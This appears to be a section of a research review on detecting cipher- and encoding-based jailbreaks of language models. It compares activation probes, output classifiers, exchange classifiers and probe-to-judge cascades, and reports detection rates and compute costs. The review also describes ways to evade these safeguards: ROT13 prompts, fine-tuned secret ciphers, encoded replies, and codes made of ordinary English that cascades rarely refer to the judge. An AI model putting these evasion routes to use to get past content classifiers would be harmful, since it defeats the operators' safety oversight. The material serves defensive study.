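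A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection when an operator allows few false alarms. On plain-text biology exchanges, He and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 98.21%, against 97.40% for Cunningham and colleagues' probe. Despite this small gap, the detection rate of He and colleagues' probe was 35.55% higher at a 1% false alarm rate. The cipher results do not include detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

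*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) examines how customers could misuse fine-tuning services to teach a model a secret code. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, on seven ciphers. They trained a probe on four of the ciphers and tested it on the other three, where it caught between 96.8% and 99.5% of harmful prompts. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught at most 0.2% in any of the seven.

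A Claude Sonnet model, told to watch for ciphers and reject encrypted messages, caught every harmful prompt in five of seven ciphers. In the other two, whose output looks like ordinary English, it caught 45.8% and 80.7%. The model may therefore have rejected prompts in the first five because they looked encrypted, without decoding them.

Similarly, the probe could have scored well just by detecting that the model was processing a cipher, because the researchers did not test harmless requests in the ciphers.

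The two studies also differ on whether a probe needs enciphered training examples. In the 2025 study, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers but improved sharply once its training data included one family of ciphers. He and colleagues' probes needed no enciphered examples, possibly because they combined activations from all layers over many tokens, while the 2025 probe used one layer's activations at the last token. Another possible reason for the difference is that the 2025 probe learned from the enciphered examples to treat any cipher as harmful. He and colleagues' results are better evidence of whether probes can detect meaning, because AUROC compares harmful exchanges with harmless ones. Their probes' near-chance scores before fine-tuning also suggest that the probes were not simply detecting the cipher's format.

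Neither study tested a vocabulary that a user defines during the conversation. A probe should in principle handle one, since the definitions affect the generator's activations, but the evidence so far comes from models that learned ciphers through fine-tuning.

Probes have other limits:

- A company that rents a model through an API usually cannot attach a probe, because it has no access to the activations.
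- Neither study tested attackers who deliberately adapt their prompts to mislead the probe.
- Probes can still misjudge text that the generator has understood. Most of the probes in He and colleagues' study flagged a harmless conversation about strategy in a video game where the player spreads a disease.

Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorems cover filters without access to the model's internals, so they leave open whether a reliable probe exists.

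### Checking the reply

A classifier that checks the reply may not need to decode the prompt. Suppose a service forbids baking advice and a user sends "onxr n pnxr", which is "bake a cake" in ROT13. The input classifier passes it, and the generator answers with a cake recipe in plain English. An output classifier that recognises recipes will stop the reply, whatever cipher the request used. But if the generator writes the recipe in ROT13 too, the output classifier has to decode it.

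Amazon Bedrock relies mainly on checking the reply. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends letting encoded prompts through to the generator and checking what it writes. AWS argues against trying to decode every prompt because users can layer several encodings or mix encoded passages with ordinary text. It also expects such decoding to slow the service and cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and program code. With this method, a student who asks what a base64 string means gets an answer unless the answer itself breaks a rule.

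Bedrock protects its output check with a second filter that blocks requests for encoded replies. Customers who want a stricter rule can add encoded text to their list of denied topics, which blocks it in both prompts and replies, or ban one encoding such as Morse code. AWS advises customers to test their settings on both real encodings and harmless text that looks encoded. AWS gives no detection or false alarm rates for any of these defences.

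The weak point is the filter meant to catch requests for encoded replies. Such a request can itself be in code, and the filter, like any other input classifier, may fail to decode it even when the generator can. Checking the reply can also come too late if the generator controls tools, since it may act on a request before it writes an answer.

Disguising a reply makes it less useful to the person who asked for it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored 74.2% in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% with two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Guessing would score 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers worry about the gap between the two jailbreak scores because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces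 accuracy less.

When a reply is in an invented language, the classifier also needs the word list from the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier receives both the prompt and the reply, but it still has to apply the word list correctly, which may be difficult for a small model.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack both this design and an older system with separate input and output classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier therefore had about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but it used 50% more computation.

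The difference in rates could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, it would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. Other results also suggest that the exchange classifier is less vulnerable, though. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and each took 27 hours to find on average. Only one such attack worked on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The counts cover every kind of attack, so they do not show how much of any improvement came from better handling of disguised replies.

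### Sending unreadable text to a slower judge

Reasoning judges are too slow to check every message, so an operator might use one only where a faster classifier is likely to fail. This arrangement is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. A probe scores each message and decides the case if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. A language model decides the rest. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more messages to the language model, which costs more.

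This rule works if the first classifier has low confidence on messages it cannot decode. Embedding classifiers may instead give wrong labels with high confidence, as Reflex-Guard did on base64 without its decoder. A cascade that starts with such a classifier needs a separate way to detect unreadable text, such as Zychlinski and Kainan's count of characters per token.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are encoded, and 20 of the encoded ones are harmful. A fast guard checks each request in 0.19 seconds, the time Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard 8B. A reasoning judge takes 5 seconds per request. The operator refers requests with few characters per token to the judge, which covers 95% of the encoded requests and 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

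The judge then receives 950 encoded requests and about 7,990 ordinary ones, or 0.894% of the total. The average delay is

0.19 + 0.00894 × 5 = 0.235 seconds

Sending every request to the judge would take 5 seconds per request. The average wait does not show that about one user in 112 waits more than 5 seconds, or that nearly nine in ten of those users wrote ordinary text.

The cascade also causes far fewer false alarms than a rule that blocks unreadable text. Blocking every referred request would reject about 8,920 harmless ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of those, the cascade would reject about 180.

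Detection depends on both stages. If the fast guard passes every encoded request that it does not refer, then

share caught = share referred × judge's detection rate

If the signal refers 95% of harmful requests to the judge and the judge catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, or about 17 of the 20. One of the three missed requests never reaches the judge, and the judge passes the other two. The table shows what happens if the signal misses more.

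| Harmful encoded requests referred | Caught by a judge with 90% detection | Caught by a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |

A better judge cannot catch a request that is never referred to it. An operator who tests the judge directly on encoded requests would measure 90% in every row and could overlook the missed referrals. The share of requests referred can also vary greatly between disguises, and with this signal it would be close to zero for a code made of ordinary English words.

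A first stage that searches for a topic, such as OpenAI's fast biology classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues mention, has a similar weakness. It has little evidence of the topic if the topic is visible only after decoding.

Using a probe as the first stage would make referral depend on how the generator represents the text internally, not on how the text looks. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe monitors every exchange and refers about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone.

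Using a probe also takes much less compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier cascade, a small language model checked all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute, even though the second-stage model used three times as much for each check. Replacing the small model with a probe cut the total by a factor of eight. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system. Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate results for ciphers, so He and colleagues' experiment remains the better evidence that a probe would refer them.

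Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and its very low GardenBench score suggests it may decode ciphers poorly. If the second stage cannot decode a request that the probe correctly referred, its low score could cancel out the probe's high one. An operator who expects ciphers might do better with a reasoning judge at this stage. At a referral rate of 5.5%, a judge that takes 5 seconds would add an average of 0.275 seconds to each request. The operator would also have to send the judge the earlier messages, in case they define an invented language.
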